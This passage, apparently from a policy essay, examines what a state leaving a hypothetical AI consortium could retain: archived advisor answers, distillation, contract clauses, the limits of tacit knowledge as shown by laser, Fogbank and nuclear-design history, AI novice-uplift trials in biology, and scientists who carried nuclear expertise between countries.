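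If a consortium hid the reasoning of its superhuman system, a minister would have little means of checking the system's recommendations. Members would probably demand to see the reasoning on the most important questions, and those records would also be the most useful to a member planning to train its own model.

A commercial developer can reduce what unwelcome customers collect. Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards cut the data available to these customers by around 90 to 99%. The safeguards do not affect answers that rivals had already saved, and a consortium would have the same problem when a member left. Export controls might not help either, since Osmonbekov (2026) notes that the American ones did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The founders would need their own rule against training on the advisor's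 answers.

Anthropic points out that a teacher model's safeguards do not pass to a student model trained on its answers. If a departing member trained a model on the shared advisor's answers, that model might not refuse to help with weapons even if the advisor did, and the consortium would have no say in how the member used it.

### Contracts that deal with knowledge after a partnership ends

Companies that share secrets face a similar problem when they part, and their contracts offer the founders of a consortium three models.

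A return-or-destroy clause requires the recipient to hand back or delete confidential material, often with a signed statement that it has done so. It commonly lets the recipient keep one copy for legal records. The Vienna Convention leaves open whether a member that leaves a consortium may keep using its archive. Under a return-or-destroy clause, doing so would clearly be a breach, but the other members could not verify the deletion. The clause would also have to cover summaries, translations and any AI model that the departing member had trained on the answers.

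There is a precedent for requiring the deletion of trained models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had to delete photos it had wrongly kept and the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. But the commission had legal power over an American company, and no regulator has that kind of power over a state.

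A residuals clause does nearly the opposite. It lets the recipient's staff use ideas and know-how they remember unaided after seeing confidential material. It usually excludes anything they memorised on purpose and gives no licence to patents or copyrights. Companies accept such clauses because engineers can't forget on command, and because they don't want to face a lawsuit whenever one of those engineers works on something similar. The company sharing the material takes the risk that the recipient's staff may remember and use the most valuable part.

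In a consortium, a residuals clause would let officials use the central idea of a proof they had studied, but not a database of 25 million answers. A trained model would be harder to classify. The departing member might argue that its model contained only what it had learned from the documents, not the documents themselves. The founders could prevent that argument by defining memory in the clause as human memory.

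Research consortia use access rights to set who may use the project's results and on what terms. Under DESCA, a model agreement for research projects with European Union funding, a partner that leaves voluntarily and with the others' consent keeps access rights to the results produced up to the date it leaves, but a partner that the others remove for breaching its duties loses its rights. In either case, the departing partner must continue to give the others access to its own contribution.

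This would suit a consortium better than a blanket duty to delete. A state that followed the rules when it withdrew could keep using the medicines and software it had developed with the advisor's help, which would give it a reason to comply. However, an expelled state would lose only the right to use the answers it had received, and would still have all of them on file.

### The argument that knowledge cannot be returned

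All three clauses face the same objection. A state that returns a document, unlike one that returns a borrowed machine, may still have a copy, and its officials have certainly read it. By the time the state leaves, it may also have acted on the answer by building a factory, signing a trade agreement or training a model. Deleting the text would undo none of this, so on this view a consortium can control an answer only before sending it.

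The argument is close to conclusive for complete answers but weaker for the rest of the archive. A negotiating assessment loses most of its value even if nobody returns it, and a state that cannot buy the machines cannot use the chip recipe. The value of a training set depends on its size, variety and detail. While the state is still a member, the consortium could influence all three by rationing answers, dating them or keeping them in a reading room.

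Rationing answers would prevent distillation altogether only if the limit were very low, because Muennighoff and colleagues obtained a large gain from 1,000 examples. A member allowed 100 questions a day could collect 1,000 answers in ten days. A looser limit could still keep a member from building a collection as large and varied as DeepSeek's, but it would make the advisor less useful to hospitals and schools. Members would also save their questions for whatever they valued most, which might well be AI.

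Dating means giving answers in a form that expires. For example, the advisor could send a grid operator a daily plan for running the power stations but keep back the software that produces the plans. A state that left after five years would have about 1,800 old plans but no plan for the next day. Dating would work well against ordinary use of the archive but badly against distillation, because a model could still learn good planning from expired plans. It would also make the member conspicuously dependent on the consortium, which is one reason some governments would want their own system.

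The consortium could let officials study an answer in a reading room on its premises but not take a copy away. Governments have tried this with trade negotiations. In early 2016, German members of parliament could read drafts of the planned trade agreement between the European Union and the United States in a guarded room in Berlin, where they could take notes but not make copies. That May, Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the negotiating texts. Whoever leaked them, copies also existed outside the reading room.

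A stricter room could still slow down bulk collection. Suppose an official copies 20 words a minute by hand for six hours a day, or 7,200 words, and a useful answer with its reasoning runs to 3,000 words. Copying 1,000 answers would take one person about 417 working days, and copying 800,000 would take more than 330,000. Ten officials could copy the smaller set in two months if nobody stopped them, but they could not realistically copy the larger one. The room would be impractical for long computer programs or engineering drawings, because members need to have these at home to use them. It would also do little to protect a short, complete answer. A good mathematician could probably remember the main idea of an 18-page proof and write it up again at home.

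## Tacit knowledge and whether answers are enough to rebuild a capability

An engineer who has read the advisor's recipe for a computer chip may still be unable to make the chip. The engineer may lack tacit knowledge, which is the skill and judgement that people gain from practice and from working with skilled people, and that documents do not fully convey. An archive of answers contains only explicit knowledge, which people can pass on in full as text, data or code. How useful the archive is to a departing member depends on how much tacit knowledge the member also needs, and on whether the member's engineers acquired any while they still had the advisor.

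### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's three kinds

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea. "We can know more than we can tell," Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example of people who recognise a face but cannot say how. An earlier example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers to that side, and the bicycle follows a curve that brings it upright. Polanyi worked out how sharp the curve has to be:

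curvature of the path ∝ angle of lean / speed²

A cyclist riding twice as fast needs only a quarter of the curvature in their path to balance the same lean. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied nuclear weapons designers, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today). The difference between "has not" and "cannot" matters here because a superhuman advisor might write down things that no human expert ever has.

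Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One of these, relational tacit knowledge, stays unwritten because of how people deal with one another. An expert may be keeping a secret, may not realise what a newcomer doesn't know, or may never have noticed that a certain habit matters. Someone could in principle write down any given piece of this knowledge.

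Somatic tacit knowledge stays unwritten because of how human bodies and brains work. Engineers could program Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle into a robot, but a person has to learn to balance by riding.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on knowing the unwritten habits of local drivers. According to Taber's (2013) review of Collins's book, Collins compares the people in a society to the neurones in a brain and regards individuals as parasites on what the society knows.

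A very good advisor could probably put most relational knowledge into words. It could answer more small questions than a human expert would have the patience for, and could ask an engineer what had already gone wrong. Details that nobody had noticed would be harder, because the advisor would have to work them out from theory or measurements. For somatic knowledge, it could suggest exercises and correct mistakes, but the learner would still have to practise. Collective knowledge would be the hardest. Collins doubted that machines could acquire it without living in a society, which may have been too pessimistic, since language models have now learned a good deal of social convention from text. But even a perfect description of how a good research group works would not give a state such a group.

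### Copying a laser

Collins had begun with a case study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory in Quebec announced in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how British laboratories learned to build their own. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced where each had got the necessary information. Nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Contact with a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough.

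In an interview with Physics Today, Collins explained what the circuit diagram left out. It showed a wire running from a large capacitor, which stores electric charge, to an electrode at the top of the laser. Scientists who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those with only the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long for the laser to work.

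Taber counts this sort of laboratory craft as collective knowledge. The wire fits the relational kind better, because anyone who knew that its length mattered could have written "keep this short" on the diagram. If most laboratory craft is like this, a patient advisor could supply a lot of it. But people with working lasers did not always know which features made the lasers work, so even an honest account of everything they knew could leave out an essential one.

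The study covers a few laboratories and a single device. Some of the scientists were also competitors who held information back, which is a different obstacle from being unable to put it into words. Lack of contact delayed laboratories, but several had working copies of the laser within a few years of its announcement.

### Whether people could forget how to design nuclear weapons

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories and found that designers relied heavily on personal judgement. Computer models simplified what happened in an explosion, so designers had to know when to trust the models. They developed this judgement over years of working with older designers and comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests.

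After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if governments stopped designing and testing them for long enough, the judgement involved would disappear with the people who had it. In that sense the world could uninvent nuclear weapons, and a government that wanted them later would have to reinvent much of the skill even if it still had the documents.

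Their historical evidence includes the first American bomb project. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American bomb through espionage in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. That delay is limited evidence for the importance of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build the reactors that made its plutonium.

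A determined state could still try again after uninvention in this sense. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and its first bomb exploded in July 1945. A later programme would have the advantage of knowing that such a bomb works. If it could recruit comparable people and obtain the material, the lost skill might delay it by a few years. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, therefore treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions and changing how people think about the weapons.

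The same process could affect an AI consortium's members. Engineers who train large models also use small trials to predict how a much larger run will behave, and they learn when their predictions are wrong. A training ban would end that experience in every member's own laboratories, much as the end of testing did for weapons designers. After ten years, a member might have an excellent archive but almost nobody who had seen a large training run fail.

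### Remaking Fogbank

A well-known case of forgotten manufacturing is Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, an American submarine-missile warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until the late 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to make more to refurbish the warheads. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, reports that the NNSA had by then lost almost all its institutional knowledge of how to make Fogbank.

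Congress's auditors blamed the loss on poor record-keeping. The NNSA replied, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that many of the experienced staff had retired and that anyone starting to produce such a complex material should expect difficulties. Solving them took until about 2008. The agency considers the new material at least as good as the old.

The Los Alamos article attributed the main problem to an impurity that one of the original ingredients had contained and a modern cleaning step removed. The people who first made Fogbank had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have passed that on before they retired. Scientists had to discover it by comparing materials and running tests. The retirements clearly did harm, but the common explanation, lost tacit knowledge, does not account for this problem.

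One of the richest states in the world, with old warheads to examine, needed about eight years to repeat something it had already done. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concluded that the government had only needed to give the work some emphasis, which seems to understate the difficulty. A departing member could have similar trouble even with an accurate answer from the advisor. A process that worked in another member's factory might fail at home because of a difference that nobody had recorded.

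### Secrecy and organisation in biological weapons programmes

Skilled people are not enough if their organisation keeps them apart. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined why biological weapons programmes tended to achieve less than expected given their resources. That paper and the later book of the same name attribute many of the failures to how managers organised the work and whether specialists could talk to each other. The book draws on archives and on interviews with scientists from the former American and Soviet programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including those of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

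Secrecy made matters worse because a covert programme has to restrict who knows what, so the people who could solve a problem may never hear of it. A consortium member that secretly trained its own system would face the same difficulty, while one that had withdrawn openly could let its engineers talk freely and recruit from abroad.

In a podcast interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not expect AI to make tacit knowledge less important, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Revill and Jefferson (2023) think that information and communications technology has already eroded some of the tacit knowledge in the life sciences. Both views could be right, since technology can remove one obstacle and leave another that is just as hard. But both rest mostly on evidence from before people had capable AI assistants.

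### A bomb design from open literature

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Nth Country Experiment. In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether a country without nuclear secrets could design a bomb. Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the laboratory hired two young physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons, and that a third joined later. They could use computers, but they had to rely on published information. They still needed security clearances, because American law treated whatever they worked out about nuclear explosives as secret.

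According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the project, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The physicists took about three person-years to produce a design, and one participant called the work "truly a do-it-yourself project". According to press interviews summarised in the National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003), they later learned that a bomb built to their design would have been about as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

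The result was a design on paper, which nobody built or tested. According to a record in the National Security Archive collection, the laboratory ruled out engineering and fabrication problems from the start so that the physicists could concentrate on the design. The physicists also did not have to obtain the nuclear material, which has been the main obstacle for many states. Dennis's partial list of what a country needs, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, includes processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, institutions able to manage a large construction project, and a test site.

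According to the Nuclear Museum, an internal critique by two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, also raised doubts about the design. It found that the laboratory's own calculations, which used computer programs the physicists did not have, disagreed with the physicists' results. Censors have blacked out so much of the critique that outsiders cannot tell how serious the disagreement was.

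The experiment still counts against a strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim. Three able people without a mentor made substantial progress using explicit knowledge alone, at least on a crude design. The result does not contradict their account of how professional designers worked, or their point that turning a design into a weapon took thousands of people. Similarly, a departing member's engineers might train a useful model from public methods but need far more judgement to match the shared advisor.

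### Novices with AI in a real laboratory

Since 2025 researchers have tested more directly what AI answers can do for people without practical skill. The largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet but no AI.

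For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five molecular biology tasks. The staff taught them safety but not the techniques. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | Ratio of 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62 |
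| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Estimated success on a typical task | 1.42 times as high | Baseline | 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 |

The P values give the chance of seeing at least as large an advantage for the AI group if AI made no difference. Only the result for regular attenders in the third row is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The last row comes from a statistical model that pools all five tasks, which the researchers chose after the trial. Under this model, a modest benefit is more likely than not, but the result is also consistent with no benefit.

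So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. In an account published by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, one of the trial's authors says that the result surprised most of these forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of the risk from AI.

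AI seemed to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group than in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey manual technique and what healthy cells look like better than text does.

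Scientists traditionally learn to grow cells from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group did it without a mentor or AI. Videos and repeated attempts were apparently enough, which fits poorly with the theory of tacit knowledge.

### Later work on the trial

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They read participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the hardest tasks, which began with choices participants could make entirely at a computer and ended with work by hand.

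The AI models often gave wrong advice, and many participants in the AI group failed before their manual skill mattered. In the original coding, 56 people in this group made the first choice correctly and 12 of them completed the task. That success rate of 21% makes handwork look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people went into the laboratory with a combination of choices that could have worked, and measured against those 29, the success rate was 41%.

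The 41% may slightly overstate the novices' ability, since people who made the right choices at the computer were probably also more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that the trial measured a barrier of tacit knowledge. The trial may largely have measured the faults of mid-2025 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit.

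AI already helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The same review describes the evidence on laboratory work as mixed.

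The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is more confident about laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one demanding procedure. In internal studies, the institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that the models were more helpful than experts with doctorates when an experiment went wrong. But writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, and it is unclear from the finding about novices how many would have succeeded without AI.

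### The argument that answers are not enough

These studies bear on a simple argument, which a consortium's founders might find reassuring:

1. Rebuilding a capability requires tacit knowledge.
2. Answers do not convey tacit knowledge.
3. Therefore, a member that leaves with answers alone cannot rebuild the capability.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but each is only partly true.

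### How much tacit knowledge rebuilding requires

How much tacit knowledge the state needs depends on what it wants to rebuild. A chip factory needs all three of Collins's kinds. Training an AI model needs almost no bodily skill, so it mostly requires relational knowledge, which the advisor could largely explain, and the collective knowledge of a good team.

Skills also differ in how long they take to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue against grouping routine technique with expert judgement. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, but learning to diagnose a failure that no document describes takes years. They conclude that inexperience is a poor defence against biological misuse, because the simplest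 forms of misuse need only the basic skills. By contrast, the engineers of a departing member that wanted to match the shared advisor would already have the basic skills but lack the judgement that takes years to learn.

Quick tests can partly replace judgement. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Scientists' experience fits this contrast. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it with laboratory work.

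Suppose a team without an experienced guide needs forty failed attempts to master a process. If each attempt is a piece of software that takes an hour to test, the team finishes in about a working week. If each is a three-week laboratory experiment, the team needs 120 weeks, or about two years and four months. If each is a three-month full-scale training run, the team needs ten years.

AI engineers can test most of their code in minutes and can try new methods on small models, which even a strict consortium might permit. But some problems appear only in very large runs, where they would have few chances to learn from mistakes. The premise is therefore weak for most of the software and much stronger for the last and most expensive stage.

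### What answers can convey

The second premise is close to true of documents but less true of conversation. If a physicist building a TEA laser had described the set-up to a good advisor, who could ask questions, the advisor could have asked how long the wire was. An AI advisor given photographs and measurements might notice things that a visiting expert would miss. The disappointing results with mid-2025 models do not establish an upper limit on how much a superhuman tutor could help.

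Current systems still fall well short of that in laboratory science. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the criteria derived from the laboratory's actual decisions. They interpreted past experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. Human experts find it hard to put into words how they judge which fact matters at a given moment.

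Some physical skills can be transferred to a machine. In *BioAgent* (2026), people wearing virtual-reality equipment controlled a robot to teach it routine laboratory movements. The trained robot removed the lid from a culture plate in all 50 trials and tightened the cap of a tube in 84% of them. The learned skill is stored as a computer file. A departing member could copy that file as easily as a document and use it on the same kind of robot, although a skilled person had to demonstrate the movement first.

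A human learner cannot copy skill in this way and has to practise, so the consortium's members would acquire very different amounts of tacit knowledge from the same answers. Two states might both ask how to run a new type of power grid. In one, engineers build a test network, make mistakes and discuss them with the advisor for three years. In the other, officials file the answers for later. When both states leave, their archives may be identical, but only the first state has engineers who can run the grid.

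Even people who use AI constantly may learn little from it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI help and 100 played without it. The helped players finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, against 21.5 for the others. When they later played without help, their advantage was a quarter of a disc, too small to distinguish from chance. A brief game is a poor model of years of engineering, and the AI helped people play instead of giving them lessons. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a state which has long followed good advice can manage without it.

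### Once nobody can ask a follow-up question

A member that had left could still read the advisor's earlier answers, but it could not report that an attempt had failed and ask why. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. An advisor can deal with these as they arise, whereas its earlier answers help only if somebody has already asked about the same failure in similar conditions.

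Mistakes in the archive would also stay there. A superhuman advisor would presumably make far fewer than the models in the 2025 trial, but it would sometimes lack information about a member's equipment, and an answer that is right for one factory can be wrong for another. The remaining members could report a mistake and get a correction, but the departing member would have to find it on its own, as the NNSA had to find the missing impurity.

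This loss would be smaller if the state had another AI tutor. It could give its archive to an open-weight model and ask it about each failure. The model would contain less knowledge than the shared advisor, but it could search the archive's millions of answers for similar problems and explain the results to engineers. This sort of help can improve quickly. In Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison, about a year separated the models that misled novices from the ones that mostly avoided those errors. If the consortium's training ban stopped the release of better open models, the state might be left with a model several years old.

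The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion, that a state with answers alone would take longer to rebuild and would be more likely to fail at the stages where each attempt is expensive. Neither the historical cases nor the trials show that it could never succeed. They also provide little evidence about competent engineers using AI, who would do the work in practice, because Hong and colleagues studied novices and the British laboratories that copied the laser had no AI to ask.

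In the breakout example, retained knowledge cut the work on training methods from 24 months to 9. Suppose that this reduction requires both the archive and engineers who practised with the advisor, and that the archive alone cuts the work only to 18 months. A state with only the archive would then need 21 months for breakout, including the three-month training run, instead of 15. If the archive alone cut the work to 12 months, the missing tacit knowledge would not delay breakout, because the data centre would also take 12 months to build.

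## Staff who take their expertise home

In the breakout example, a government whose engineers had practised with the shared advisor finished six months sooner than one that had only the archive. Those engineers would leave with their country, as would any of its scientists who had worked in the consortium's laboratories. In at least four well-known cases, people carried nuclear knowledge out of a shared programme and used it in another country. Staff at AI companies also regularly take what they know to new employers.

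### The British mission to Los Alamos

Britain took the atomic bomb seriously before the United States did, but it could not afford to build one during the war. By the time the two countries pooled their efforts in August 1943, the Americans expected their project to cost more than $1 billion. Britain spent about half a million pounds on its own project that year (Fakley, 1983, *The British Mission*). The senior British scientist, James Chadwick, concluded that his colleagues should drop the idea of a wartime project at home and go to work in America.

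Nineteen of the British scientists went to Los Alamos, and about 35 went to Berkeley to work on enriching uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had wanted the British at Los Alamos to form a separate group, but the laboratory spread them across its existing groups. Fakley counts six who became group heads, though other accounts give four. The laboratory kept them out of only one area, the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium.

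The partnership ended without anyone withdrawing from it. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue it after the war, but Roosevelt never told the rest of the American government, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, which made it a crime to pass on restricted nuclear information, with death as the maximum penalty. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

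British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos could still remember what they had learned there. On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and they chose William Penney, who had joined Los Alamos in 1944, to lead its design. Britain tested the bomb on 3 October 1952, almost five years and nine months after the decision.

The returning scientists also influenced which kind of bomb Britain built. Scientists who had stayed at home wanted to use enriched uranium, on which Britain had done much of the early research. The returnees argued for plutonium, although they had little experience of designing reactors and the Americans had kept them away from plutonium chemistry. Britain chose plutonium, mainly because a reactor would be cheaper than an enrichment plant. British staff who had worked on reactors at a wartime laboratory in Montreal supplied some of the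 missing expertise.

Much of the delay came from construction. Ministers approved a plutonium plant in December 1945, but its first reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, did not start until October 1950. Britain was in much the same position as the state in the breakout example whose engineers have to wait for a data centre. Even a complete set of American drawings might not have brought the test forward by much.

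Fakley writes that no one disputes that Britain benefited considerably from the mission. This is an insider's account, since Fakley was a British defence official and Penney edited the text, but the general point is hard to doubt. Fakley also reports that when the two countries resumed co-operation in 1958, they found their weapons technology had developed in remarkably similar ways. The British had worked mostly alone for eleven years by then, so they must have worked out much of the technology themselves.

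The Soviet Union also learned from the mission, because Klaus Fuchs, one of the nineteen, had been passing it information from Los Alamos. Brown thinks this largely explains how the Soviet Union could test a bomb in 1949, and says that Fuchs's exposure in 1950 ended what little chance remained of a joint British and American programme. A consortium could likewise lose knowledge to a state that never joined, through the staff of a member with no plans to leave.

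### The French scientists in Montreal

The Montreal laboratory was a joint British and Canadian project that also employed several French scientists. Some of them had escaped to Britain in 1940 with France's stock of heavy water, a rare material used in some reactors. Groves let the laboratory's staff see data from American research reactors, but not from the reactors that produced plutonium for bombs.

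Britain and the United States had agreed, without France, that neither would tell third parties about the project unless the other consented. The French scientists nevertheless told General de Gaulle about the bomb in private when he visited Ottawa in July 1944. De Gaulle set up a French atomic energy commission in October 1945, and most of the scientists joined it over the following year.

One of them, Lew Kowarski, had supervised the construction of ZEEP, a small Canadian reactor that in September 1945 became the first to operate outside the United States. He then managed the construction of France's first reactor, Zoé, which started on 15 December 1948, between two and three years after the French scientists came home. Zoé used heavy water, as ZEEP did, so they were building a type they already knew.

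France had to find its own materials because, by the end of the war, Britain and the United States controlled 97% of the world's uranium through a joint purchasing body. It relied on uranium it had hidden from the Germans and heavy water from Norway, which were enough for a small research reactor but not for a weapons programme.

### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco designs

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium in centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, began work in 1972 for a Dutch laboratory contracted to the project. He saw secret designs, some of which the laboratory had asked him to translate, although he was neither a citizen of a member state nor a Urenco employee.

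Frits Veerman, a technician and photographer who worked with Khan, noticed secret papers at Khan's home and became suspicious of his many questions. Veerman reported this, but nobody acted, and he eventually lost his job. In 2020, a Dutch authority for whistleblowers recognised that Veerman had been wronged. Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

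The list may have been as valuable as the designs. Pakistan could not make many of the parts, but it could order them from European companies that already knew how to make them. In July 1976 the government founded a laboratory that Khan soon led, and the laboratory first enriched uranium in 1978. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. China had reportedly given it a bomb design in the early 1980s, so the weapon did not depend on Khan's knowledge alone.

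The Soviet Union captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, at the end of the Second World War, and he helped develop the gas centrifuge there with other Austrian and German prisoners. After returning to the West in 1956, he rebuilt the machine from memory and had a working version by 1960. Most modern gas centrifuges descend from this design.

### The Soviet recall from China

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised it a sample bomb. Relations then worsened, and in June 1959 Moscow told Beijing it would not send the bomb. In July 1960 Moscow announced it was recalling all its technical experts from China, nearly 1,400 people in many industries. They left within weeks and took many of their drawings with them.

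China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over four years later. The Soviet teachers had been teaching for several years before the recall, and China kept the plants that Soviet engineers had helped to design and equip. These included the unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which later produced uranium for the bomb. China also had its own scientists, some of whom had worked at the joint institute at Dubna, which also trained North Koreans, while others had studied in Europe or the United States.

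### Why the cases cannot show how much time people saved

| Case | What people carried or kept | What they lacked | Years to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | People with experience of most of Los Alamos | Plutonium chemistry, production reactors, American documents | 5¾, from the decision to the first test |
| France | People with experience of heavy-water reactors | Data on plutonium production, a large uranium supply | 2 to 3, from their return to the first reactor |
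| Pakistan | Khan, centrifuge designs, a list of suppliers | Industry able to make the parts, a bomb design | About 2½ from Khan's return to the first enriched uranium, and 22½ to the first test |
| China | Trained staff, partly built plants | Soviet experts, many drawings, the promised sample bomb | 4¼, from the recall to the first test |

The last column is weak evidence that a country with the right people needs about four years, because a small research reactor is much easier to build than a bomb. The starting dates are also a matter of choice. Britain's bomb took almost seven years if we count from when ministers approved the plutonium plant.

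The more serious problem is that time saved is a difference between two numbers:

time saved = time without the returning staff − time with them

Britain took about five years and nine months to build an atomic bomb, but we don't know how long it would have taken without its mission to Los Alamos. The mission saved a little over two years if Britain would otherwise have needed eight, but only about three months if it would have needed six.

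France tested its first bomb in February 1960, more than seven years after Britain. Both countries had staff from Montreal and only Britain had staff from Los Alamos, but the gap mostly reflects two other differences. French governments did not commit to building a bomb until the 1950s, and Britain had a better supply of uranium.

The cases are also famous because they succeeded. A list that included every scientist who went home and achieved nothing would probably show a much weaker effect, but nobody keeps one. Libya failed even with many of the things that Khan had brought to Pakistan. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from his network from the 1990s onwards, but when it gave up the programme in December 2003, it had no working enrichment plant. Much of the equipment was still in boxes, and Libya had few engineers who could use it.

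Pakistan might also have managed to enrich uranium without the designs in Khan's documents, though it would have taken longer. R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that several countries developed basic centrifuges with small teams and little foreign help.

### Statistics on nuclear assistance

Statistical studies deal with part of this problem, because they include states that received help and never built a weapon. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig examined what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance, which means help designing a weapon, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help building a plant that can produce it. States that had received such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, while ordinary civilian assistance made no clear difference. The recipients included China, Israel and Pakistan, which built weapons,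 but also Japan and Brazil, which did not.

Matthew Fuhrmann disagrees about civilian help. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), he collected more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear co-operation signed between 1950 and 2000. States that had received more of this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, particularly if they faced a military threat. Fuhrmann argues that this is partly because civilian projects train scientists and engineers who can later work on weapons.

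Kroenig and other critics challenged this in a 2010 exchange in the journal *International Security*. The dispute is partly about what to count, since a signed agreement may lead to a reactor and hundreds of trained staff or to almost nothing. It is also about cause and effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so that ambition could explain both the agreement and the weapon.

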